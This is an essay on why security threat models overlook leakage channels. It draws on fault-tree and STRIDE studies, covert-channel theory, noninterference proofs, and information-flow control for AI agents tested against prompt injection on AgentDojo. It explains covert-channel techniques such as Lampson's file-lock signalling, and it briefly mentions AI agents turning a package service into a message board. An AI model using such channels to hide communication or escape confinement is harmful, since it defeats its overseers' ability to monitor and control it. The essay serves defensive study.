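A fault tree starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people allow for major causes that such a tree leaves out. They reprinted the main figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". The psychologists asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and estimate how many of the delays came from each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups each saw a tree missing three of the named branches. The psychologists told everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably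 didn't cover every possibility.

Removing a branch from the page doesn't make cars more reliable, so its share should move to "all other problems". If the full-tree group gave a share q to "other" and shares pᵢ to the branches that are now missing, the new estimate should be

"other" = q + sum of the missing pᵢ.

For the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, this is 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8 percent. The students who saw that tree answered 14 percent.

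| Group | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent among the students who saw the first of these trees. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. An incomplete list of dangers can therefore make the whole system look safer.

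The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. In the researchers' own figures, though, the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share, while students with the same tree moved about one sixth. The groups were small, so chance could explain some of that gap. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.

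Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the effect: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that causes missing from the tree don't come to mind. Ambiguity means that people may file a missing cause under a visible branch, for example by counting a starter fault as a battery problem. Credibility means that they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. A threat modeller would need a different remedy for each, such as better prompts, clearer definitions, or a note on how the author compiled the list.

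The fault-tree experiment is good evidence that people trust an incomplete list too much. It is weaker evidence about how lists become incomplete, because the psychologists removed the branches themselves and asked the students to estimate percentages, not to name missing causes. The students had probably heard of most ways a car can fail. A designer who has never heard of a timing attack cannot recall one, so the effect could well be larger for unintended channels.

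### Students with a checklist in hand

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied how 57 final-year master's students in computer science built threat models from scratch. The students used STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack that analysts apply to a diagram of a system's data flows.

The students had to analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers, used by journalists, managers, advertisers and subscribers. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a published catalogue of threats. After three lectures and a four-hour lab session, each team had around ten days to finish its report. The work counted heavily towards the final grade, so the students had good reason to be thorough.

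Two of the researchers went through the catalogue and agreed on which threats applied to the system. They then marked each report separately, counting the correct, incorrect and overlooked threats. They disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the 260 threats they reviewed, and settled those cases by discussion. In the third year, the students analysed a version of the system with some security controls already in place, and only one of the two researchers marked their reports.

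| | First two years | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
| Average time spent per team | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Precision (share of reported threats that were correct) | 81% | 76% |
| Recall (share of applicable threats that the team found) | 36% | 31% |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. The median recall was about 26 percent, so the typical team did worse than the average.

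The students had a catalogue that listed every threat they overlooked, so an incomplete list can't explain the omissions. Faulty diagrams can't explain them either, because the researchers judged all the diagrams from the first two years to be correct. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that teams kept forgetting, but found no pattern. They had the impression that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students. The catalogue offered 16 kinds of information disclosure and 20 ways to make a service unavailable, and applying the whole catalogue to every element of an average diagram would have produced 214 threats.

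The number of correct threats a team found was unrelated to the hours it reported spending. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them. This result is weak because there were only ten teams, but it is a reason to be wary when an analyst says the exercise went smoothly.

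Professionals might do better than students, but the researchers cite a Microsoft report that most practitioners there had at most two hours of training in threat modelling, less than these students had. STRIDE did help. Before using it, the third-year teams assumed that the system had some way of checking who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring of suspicious logins.

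How a method divides up the system also affects what people miss. Analysts can apply STRIDE to each element of the diagram or to each interaction between elements. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which the two variants differed significantly in recall, but not in precision or productivity.

Kim Wuyts and colleagues evaluated LINDDUN, a comparable method for privacy threats, in three studies published as *Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling* (2014). They examined whether its results were correct and complete, and how productive, reliable and easy to use the method was. They judged the findings encouraging overall but saw room for improvement. In the later *Knowledge is Power*, Wuyts, Sion and colleagues write that the outcome of privacy threat modelling depends strongly on the analyst's experience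 and expertise. They see a reusable catalogue as a way to share some of that expertise, but a catalogue can contain only what its compilers knew.

### When the answer key has gaps

This limit also applies to the researchers' marking. The STRIDE study counted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched an entry in the catalogue. Suppose a team had noticed that the newspaper server's reply time reveals whether an article is already in its cache. If no entry covered this threat, the researchers would have marked it incorrect, and missing it would not have lowered any team's recall.

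The true recall is therefore probably lower than the published figure. If the catalogue contains a share c of all the real threats, and the teams find nothing outside it, then

true recall = c × measured recall.

With c = 0.7, a measured recall of 36 percent would mean a true recall of 25 percent. The study can't provide c, because that would require a list of everything the catalogue omits.

Researchers could estimate how many channels have been missed by having two experts list them separately. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one expert lists n₁ channels, the other lists n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Lists of 20 and 15 channels with 10 in common would suggest a total of 30. The experts would have named 25 of these between them, leaving about five unidentified.

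But this estimate assumes that the two experts find channels independently. Two people who work from the same catalogue will tend to find the same entries and miss the channels it leaves out. If both list the same 20 entries, the formula gives a total of 20, as if nothing were missing. The two experts in the STRIDE study decided together which threats applied, so their work can't support even this rough estimate. A better check would add someone from another field, such as a network engineer or a specialist in timing attacks.

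Extending the list of threats helps, but it doesn't show when to stop. *How to Model Privacy Threats in the Automotive Domain* points out that somebody has to discover a new threat and check that it doesn't duplicate an existing entry, and that the question of completeness then comes up again. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) also notes that threat analysis doesn't guarantee completeness.

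The gaps are also unlikely to be random, because experts build lists from cases they have seen or read about. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of how often each cause killed people closely followed the coverage. Security lists may be similarly biased towards attacks that leave evidence and make news.

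### Three methods on one company's AI system

Threat modellers have begun to adapt their methods to generative AI. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, subtitled *A View from the Trenches*, tried three of the new methods on a real system at a small company. They began with a literature search that returned 337 papers, narrowed these to eight that described suitable methods, and chose three:

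- The AI-as-a-Service framework divides a system into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on the training data, the model and the inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds items such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram. It comes with a software tool that draws on public collections of AI threats.

The company's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Its diagram shows 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers focused on the four processes that use generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them. They compared each method's results with a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, published by the security foundation OWASP.

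| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
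| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the methods covered more than four of the nine applicable categories, and five categories had no coverage. One of these was improper output handling, which includes flaws like EchoLeak, where the browser acted on the assistant's unsafe output. A team using any of these methods on an office assistant might have missed that channel, although a good analyst could have thought of it anyway.

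The study also shows why some data flows are overlooked. Two flows in the diagram report only whether the software has processed a PDF or an email. The researchers could not naturally class them as a disclosure risk, because in principle they carry no rich, potentially sensitive information. This is reasonable if only a message's content matters, but anyone who can see the PDF's status change also learns when a document arrived and how long the software took to process it, which may hint at its length. Nobody has tested whether these messages reveal anything important, but the experiments on streamed answers are a good reason to check.

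A method could also cover the whole OWASP list and still miss most unintended channels, because none of the ten headings mentions timing, message size or shared caches. An analyst could include all three under sensitive information disclosure, but would have to think of them first.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including effort and the ability to identify threats specific to generative AI. All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system. The developers found prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable threats to know about. One said of leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt such a method, they wanted templates, a short training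 session, clear ownership and a connection to their work-tracking software.

The study covered one system at one company, and the developers rated the methods without having used them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also had to assign each threat to an OWASP category, and a different reading would change some entries in the table. The study still shows that methods designed for generative AI can leave out whole categories of threats that practitioners already recognise. The request for templates makes sense, but the fault-tree experiment suggests that each template should have a prominent space for threats it doesn't list.

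### Developers who already knew

Some designers know about a channel and leave it open. Jan Jancar and colleagues surveyed developers of cryptographic software in 2022 and found that they knew about timing attacks but did not always defend against them. These developers are among the people most likely to understand side channels, so training alone would not close every channel.

The AI providers that declined to fix the packet-size leak also knew about it, because researchers had told them, but they may have doubted that it mattered.

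### Six explanations

A threat model might leave out a channel for at least six reasons. The evidence for these explanations is uneven and mostly indirect.

| Possible explanation | Closest evidence | Measured or inferred? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagrams show only intended flows | Correct diagrams with many overlooked threats | Inferred |
| Designers leave out some observers | One student team that considered shared storage | Inferred |
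| A supplied list hides what it omits | The fault-tree experiment | Measured for car faults, inferred for threat models |
| Designers judge by what people can perceive | The status messages that researchers set aside | Inferred |
| Later optimisations add channels | Prompt caches and speculative decoding | The leaks are measured, their absence from threat models is inferred |
| Designers think a known channel isn't worth the cost of closing | The survey of cryptographic developers | Partly measured |

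The case against diagrams is plausible but largely untested. Slovic and colleagues mention a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. A diagram of what each system did could have been accurate and still shown five independent systems. The package service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board was a similar shared resource. Researchers could measure the effect by giving two groups the same system and marking shared hardware and timing on only one group's diagram, but none of these studies did so. The nearest result, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute to Mbaka and colleagues, is that written descriptions were sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging how complete an analysis was.

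The evidence on missing observers comes from one assumption recorded in the STRIDE study. One team assumed that the newspaper shared its data storage with other systems, so it had to consider more threats of information disclosure. None of the other nine teams from the first two years recorded this assumption. The instructions told everyone to consider both insiders and outsiders, but a neighbour on the same hardware doesn't fit easily into either group. One team is too little evidence to show how often designers overlook such neighbours.

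Researchers could easily test the effect of supplied lists by repeating the fault-tree experiment with a security catalogue. Half the participants would get a version with several categories removed, and everyone would estimate what share of the real threats their version leaves out. The students' benefit from STRIDE is consistent with this explanation, because a checklist can help people find the threats it names and still make them less alert to the ones it omits.

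Human perception is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. The researchers who set aside the status messages may have judged them by what a person could read in them, as someone might judge an X-ray containing a signal only a network can detect. But they may also have lacked time or used a method that considers only content. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask designers why they rejected a particular observable, then see whether a demonstration of the leak changed their minds.

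A threat model may have been right when it was written, before later optimisations were added. A company that rents a language model can draw it as a single box, and the diagram stays correct after the provider adds a cache inside the box. To show that such features make threat models outdated, researchers would need to compare threat models of known date with the dates of the changes, and companies seldom publish either.

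The student study suggests that people may run out of time or attention before they reach the end of the list, an explanation that isn't in the table. It is one of the better-supported explanations, because the students had the missed threats in writing. It also means that adding timing and message size to an already long catalogue could give people more entries they never reach.

### The case for leaving things out

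One could argue that most of these designers' omissions are sensible. At the pace Scandariato and colleagues measured, one analyst would need up to 26 working days to examine the largest diagram from the first two years exhaustively. A small company can't spend a month on every design, and doing so would take time from work on dangers criminals already exploit. Reporting every conceivable leak may also make the few that matter harder to notice.

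Some industrial evidence supports setting priorities first. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared a method that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it to the end. Participants using the risk-first method found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The other participants found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. If the priorities are right, it is worth missing some minor threats to find more of the serious ones.

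The choice can be written as a simple comparison. A defence is worth its cost if

p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly probability of a harmful leak, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the defence would prevent, and C is the yearly cost of the defence. Suppose that padding messages costs $200,000 a year and would prevent 80 percent of a $5 million loss. It pays for itself only if the leak has more than a 5 percent chance of happening each year. For a channel that works mainly in laboratories, a lower estimate could be entirely reasonable.

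This argument holds for many omissions, but the estimate of p is least reliable for channels that leave no trace, because the company would not notice an attack. Also, the provider pays for the padding, while a customer may suffer most from the leak, so a decision that is good for the company can harm its users.

The argument also covers only channels that somebody considered, because a team can't judge whether a channel is worth closing if it hasn't thought of it. Outsiders can't distinguish a channel the team rejected after careful thought from one it never thought of, because neither appears in the finished threat model.

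### Writing down what was left out

A written record of exclusions would separate the two cases. Here is an invented entry for the status messages in the market-report system:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Observable | The time at which a PDF's status changes |
| What it could reveal | When a customer sent a document, and roughly how long it is |
| Observers | Employees who can read the activity log |
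| Decision | Leave as it is |
| Reason | These employees can already open the documents |
| Decided by and when | Head of engineering, 3 March 2026 |
| Reconsider if | Anyone outside the company gets access to the log |

If this channel later causes harm, a reviewer can see that the team knew about it and can judge the reason. If the record has no entry for it, the team probably overlooked it, or someone considered it and didn't write it down. The last field is useful even if nothing goes wrong, because a later engineer can learn from it which change would invalidate the decision.

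An entry that reads "side channels are out of scope" would achieve little, because it names no observable and someone could write it without thinking of a single channel. A statement of confidence isn't much better. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common. When they put the odds of being right at 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time. A recorded reason should therefore point to a fact that someone else can check, such as who has access to the log.

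People may not keep such records unless somebody requires it. The STRIDE students were allowed to add their own assumptions if they documented them, but only two of the ten teams in the first two years did so. A company might also worry that a list of known weaknesses would help an attacker or a plaintiff. It could restrict access to the record, as it does with other security documents, but people may still write vague entries because of this worry.

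### Judging decisions after a leak

Even a good record can look damning once readers know which channel leaked, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the fault-tree researchers, demonstrated this bias in 1975. He described historical episodes to people and asked how likely various endings had been. Those he had told the ending gave it a higher probability than those he hadn't.

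The bias affects much of the evidence about designers. Their accounts are unreliable when interviewers collect them after an incident, since designers may sincerely remember having suspected the channel, or may now find it so obvious that they can't explain why they ignored it. A dated entry shows what the team wrote at the time, but a reader may still find the reasons weaker than they seemed then.

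A blind review would help with that. Suppose a company has recorded 40 decisions to exclude a channel from its threat model, and four of those channels later leaked. It could remove the outcomes, give all 40 records to outside reviewers, and ask them to pick the four decisions they find most doubtful. Random picks would include an average of only 0.4 decisions that led to leaks. If the reviewers picked three of the four, the original team probably had enough information to be more worried. If they picked none, the decisions that led to leaks may have been no worse than the rest. The reviewers would need to be unaware of the leaks, so the method would be difficult to use for a case as well known as EchoLeak.

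## Theory: what can be proved about information flow

Reviews and written records cover only the channels that somebody has thought of, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible secret and input, including combinations nobody would think to test. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1970s, and the main difficulty is still deciding what the observer can see.

### A program that must keep quiet

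Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs another person's program on private data. The customer needs the results but wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to that person. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves the customer no evidence that something went wrong.

Some escape routes are obvious. The program could save the data in a file for its owner or send him a message. Lampson also described routes that use parts of the system with another purpose:

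- **The bill.** The owner has to receive a copy, so the program can encode a few bits in it. An AI provider's usage report, which shows the number of tokens in a request, is a modern equivalent.
- **File locks.** Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open a file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and the owner's program tries to write to the file to see which it is. With two more files to keep them in step, the programs can pass a stream of bits, although the confined program never writes anything.
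- **System load.** The program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which changes how fast the owner's program runs. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably if the effect is anything above zero.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop all this, but Lampson thought that quite impractical, because even sharing a processor would break the rule. He proposed *masking* instead, where the customer fixes in advance whatever goes into the channel. For example, the customer could agree a price and a running time before the program sees any data. The operating system must then enforce this agreement, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding needless disk reads. A customer who finds this too expensive can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

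### Noninterference

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access control and encryption don't directly solve this problem. These mechanisms control who can open a file or read a message, but not what other people can work out from a program that uses it. The missing property is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* to mean that nothing one group of users does affects what another group can see.

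For a deterministic system, which always behaves the same way when given the same inputs, a simple version is

O(S(h₁, l)) = O(S(h₂, l)) for all h₁, h₂ and l,

where

- h₁ and h₂ are any two values of the secret,
- l is the public input, which the observer may know or choose,
- S is the system, so S(h₁, l) is everything it does when given h₁ and l, and
- O is the observer's view, which picks out the part of that behaviour the observer can perceive.

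Suppose a stranger asks a clinic's assistant about a named patient. The assistant always replies "I can't discuss that." If the clinic has a file on the patient, the software opens it before replying and takes 180 milliseconds. Otherwise, it takes 40. The secret h is whether there is a file, and l is the stranger's question. The result depends on the choice of O:

| What O contains | If there is a file | If there is no file | Noninterference |
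| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | "I can't discuss that." | "I can't discuss that." | Holds |
| Text and delay | The same text, 180 ms | The same text, 40 ms | Fails |
| Text and delay, to the nearest second | The same text, 0 s | The same text, 0 s | Holds |

The software is identical in all three rows. Even the last row is safe only if the stranger asks once. A hundred questions would take a total of either 18 seconds or 4 seconds, and a stranger with an ordinary watch could tell the difference. The proof therefore has to cover everything the observer can do and how precisely he can measure.

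Real systems handle long sequences of commands from many users. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, defines security for such systems by comparing two runs, one with everybody's commands and one without the commands of users who must not affect the observer. The system is secure if, for every sequence of commands, the observer gets the same output in both runs. Gu and colleagues ran an experimental version of this comparison in their prompt-cache audit, measuring the attacker's delay with and without the victim's earlier request.

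Nobody can check every sequence of commands, because there is no limit to their length. Rushby's version of a result called the *unwinding theorem* replaces that task with three conditions on single steps. To use it, an analyst first sorts the system's internal states into groups that look the same to the observer, then proves that:

1. States in the same group give the same output to any command from the observer.
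2. Any command takes two states in the same group to states that are again in one group.
3. A command from a user who must not affect the observer leaves the system in the same group.

If these conditions hold for every step, the two runs stay in the same group as each other, however long they continue. The hard part is choosing the groups, which means describing what the observer can see. Millen writes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that an analyst who couldn't find the best description got reports of channels that didn't exist.

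A description that omits something is more dangerous. Millen recalls proving "with mathematical exactitude" that the core of an experimental operating system satisfied the standard access-control model of the time. The system's designer then explained that a secret process could signal to a less secret one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model covered access to stored data and omitted what a process could learn from finding the quota used up.

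### Why a proof may not survive implementation

Engineers usually prove properties of a design and then write code that contains more detail. Goguen and Meseguer therefore say that someone must also verify that the code satisfies the design, including low-level features such as interrupt and memory handling. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically side effects of trusted software working properly, so ordinary debugging may not find them.

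A security proof about a program's design may not hold for its implementation, even when the implementation follows the design. *Language-Based Security* (Chong, 2024) gives the example of a design that allows a program to output either 42 or 7. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so seeing one of them needn't reveal anything. But a programmer could follow this design by outputting 42 when the secret is 0 and 7 when it is 1, and the output would then reveal the secret completely.

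The same could happen in a document search whose design allows results in any order. If the finished software puts the most recently edited document first, the order reveals who has been working on what. A design that requires a fixed order would rule this out.

This makes noninterference different from a rule such as "the program never deletes a file". If every permitted run of a design obeys that rule, an implementation that keeps only some of those runs obeys it too. But noninterference compares runs under different secrets, so an implementation that keeps different runs for each secret can violate it even if the design satisfies it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that the usual methods for developing a design step by step tend not to preserve security properties.

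A definition can also miss a leak. A common version of noninterference compares only runs that finish. Chong shows that this version is satisfied by a program that runs forever if a secret number is above zero and stops otherwise. An observer who waits for a reply that never comes would learn something about the number.

Like a threat model, a proof can also go out of date. Adding a prompt cache to an AI service, for example, changes S, so the proof no longer applies to the service.

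### Measuring a leak in bits

Noninterference is a yes-or-no property, and many useful systems fail it slightly. To measure the size of a leak, information theorists use *mutual information*, the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the secret:

leakage = U(h) − U(h | x)

Here, U(h) is the uncertainty about the secret h before the observation, in bits, and U(h | x) is the average uncertainty left after observing x. If the secret is a yes or no with equal odds, U(h) is 1 bit. Suppose that a reply's delay lets an observer guess the answer correctly 90 percent of the time, and that errors are equally likely for yes and no. The remaining uncertainty is

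−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so one observation leaks about 0.53 bits. If the observer can repeat the measurement and the errors are independent, the leakage grows:

| Observations | Total leakage | Best guess is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.74 bits | 90.0% |
| 3 | 0.86 bits | 97.2% |
| 5 | 0.96 bits | 99.1% |

The total can't exceed 1 bit because the secret contains no more than that, so each further observation adds less. A second observation doesn't improve the observer's best guess on average, but it shows when that guess is reliable. If the two observations agree, the guess is right almost 99 percent of the time, and if they disagree, the observer knows no more than at the start.

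A much fainter channel, which lets the observer guess correctly 55 percent of the time, leaks only 0.007 bits per observation. But a majority vote over about 160 independent observations would be right 90 percent of the time. Repeating the observation adds little if the errors have a fixed cause, such as a prompt that is always slow.

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a severe leak. Suppose one system always reveals one bit of a 64-bit encryption key, while another reveals the whole key one time in 64 and nothing otherwise. Both leak 1 bit on average. An attacker gains almost nothing from the first system, because he still has about nine quintillion keys to try. If he attacks 64 customers of the second, he can expect to get one complete key. A threat model should therefore consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the average.

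### How fast is too fast?

The US Department of Defense gave figures for tolerable leakage in its 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, one of *The Rainbow Books*. The Orange Book calls a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit in 10 seconds.

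These limits were a compromise, since reducing a channel's speed often slows the computer for everyone. They also soon became outdated. In 1999, Millen wrote that some hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable.

The same rate can be harmless for one secret and disastrous for another. This table gives the time needed to send a whole secret at each of the Orange Book's rates:

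| Secret | Size in bits | At 100 bits/s | At 1 bit/s | At 0.1 bits/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a merger is under discussion | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Short encryption key | 64 | 0.6 seconds | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| Longer encryption key | 512 | 5 seconds | 9 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| One satellite image | 2.1 million | 6 hours | 24 days | 8 months |
| Weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each | 1.6 trillion | 500 years | 50,000 years | 500,000 years |

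The satellite image and the 64-bit key come from a 1993 guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, which criticises the Orange Book's limits as not derived from any specific policy. The guide describes a hypothetical system with 10,000 classified images of crops and a channel of 10,000 bits per second. A spy could extract about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and would probably be caught if he continued for long. The guide calls this threat negligible. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second would reveal a 64-bit key that stays in use for 8 hours in under 11 minutes.

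For such a key, the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that sending all 64 bits takes longer than the key's lifetime. This limit is too high. After four hours, the channel would have carried about 29 bits, leaving some 40 billion possible keys, which a fast computer can try. By the end of the eight hours, fewer than 100 would remain. The limit should depend on how much of the secret an attacker needs, which is often less than all of it.

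The rates also assume that a planted program is sending as fast as it can. Side channels have no such sender, so their speed depends on how often the secret affects something the observer can measure. Millen writes that people wondered for years whether anyone had tried to exploit covert channels outside the laboratory, until Bob Morris answered "Yes" at a workshop. He gave no details, so his answer doesn't show how common such attacks are.

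### Closing many channels at once

A defender can try to remove a whole class of channels without identifying each leak, as in Lampson's masking. For example, if a service sends packets of one size at fixed intervals, individual sizes and delays can't depend on the text, so they reveal nothing about it to any eavesdropper.

The number of packets can still reveal the answer's length. A service can limit this by padding every answer to one of k permitted lengths, so that the length reveals at most log₂ k bits. With four permitted lengths, an eavesdropper learns at most 2 bits from each answer's length, or 20 bits from ten answers.

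Random padding gives no such simple limit, because an eavesdropper can look for patterns across many packets or repeated answers. In the Microsoft researchers' tests, a classifier still scored above 90 percent after random padding. Millen describes two similar defences against timing channels: "fuzzy time", which adds random errors to the computer's clock, and random delays in acknowledging messages. Both make each measurement less informative, but an observer with enough measurements can often recover what the noise hides.

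Fixed timing causes long waits when some tasks are much slower than others. If most replies take 2 seconds and a few take 20, making them all take the same time means everyone waits 20 seconds. Releasing replies only at 2, 5 or 20 seconds would be faster for most users and would leak at most about 1.6 bits per reply. The service must also have a rule for replies that aren't ready after 20 seconds, since a late reply would be another outcome an observer could see.

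Separating users is often simpler to reason about. If one customer's output depends only on that customer's input, no other customer can interfere with it. Giving each customer a separate prompt cache achieves this for cached text, but customers may still share a processor, a network link or a queue. Separation also doesn't prevent eavesdropping on a customer's own connection. A service may need several defences because each applies to a particular observer.

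### Labels for agents

Neither defence suits an AI agent that has to read private data and then act in the outside world. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions helps, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that defences inside the model can't be considered universal. *Information-flow control* relies less on the model because ordinary software labels the data and checks the labels before the agent acts.

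Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this kind called FIDES. CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and colleagues in the same year, has similar aims but plans the agent's work as a computer program. FIDES works as follows:

1. Each piece of data gets a label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trusted.
2. When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either source is untrusted, so is the summary.
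3. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable. The main model sees the variable's name and can pass it to another tool without reading the contents.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, a second model with no access to tools can read them. FIDES can restrict its answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. It can refuse to send an email, for example, unless every recipient may read everything in it.

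The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. They compared it with a basic agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both. The completion rates below are plain averages over the four kinds of task, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
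| Basic, without policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, and FIDES recovered some of the usefulness that the basic agent lost because of the checks. The remaining loss is large, but part of it is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. GPT-4o is also an old model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o.

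The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. It might also record the wrong readers, for example by assuming that only the people named on an email have seen it.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues settle for *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property than noninterference. It requires that changing the secret data would not change any public data if the sequence of tool calls stayed the same. They say that guaranteeing noninterference would essentially mean forbidding an agent to write anything public after it has read anything secret. Under explicit secrecy, someone who sees which tools the agent calls can still learn about the secret data. For example, if an agent looks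 up meeting rooms only when a confidential email asks for a meeting, anyone who sees the lookup learns what the email requested, even if the lookup contains none of the email's text.

Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model. An office assistant that uses FIDES could therefore still reveal the topic of a conversation through its encrypted traffic.

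Restricting answers to yes or no limits each answer to at most one bit, but an agent that asks 64 such questions could receive 64 bits, the size of the short key. The researchers didn't include this restriction in the version they tested, so the results don't show how well it works in practice.

In the EchoLeak attack, private text in the assistant's answer leaked when the browser fetched an image. FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, though its designers say a policy can also cover answers when that assumption is unsafe. A team would see a reason to add that check only if it already knew that displaying an answer can send data.

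### The observer nobody listed

The noninterference equation covers every secret and every public input, but only one O, which a person chose. One can prove that a specified observer learns nothing from a specified system, but no calculation inside the model can show that the specification includes every real observer and everything they can measure.

The founders of the field acknowledged that their work might not cover every channel. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function included all the information the system gives its users. They noted that users could presumably learn things in other ways, but did not try to describe those ways. Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and presented his own list as all the possibilities he had been able to think of.

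Including the system's entire behaviour in O does not solve the problem, because S is also a model. If S describes only text and delay, a proof about all of S still leaves out the machine's power use and its disk's error messages. Adding those makes the proof harder, and S may still be missing something else. If S were complete, most useful systems would lack the property being proved, because a computer's physical behaviour usually differs somewhere when it processes different data.

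Sceptics can reasonably conclude that a proof moves the problem from the system to its description, and that it may make people less careful, much as the shortened fault trees made starting failures seem less likely. A manager told that an assistant is "provably secure" may not ask which observer the proof assumed.

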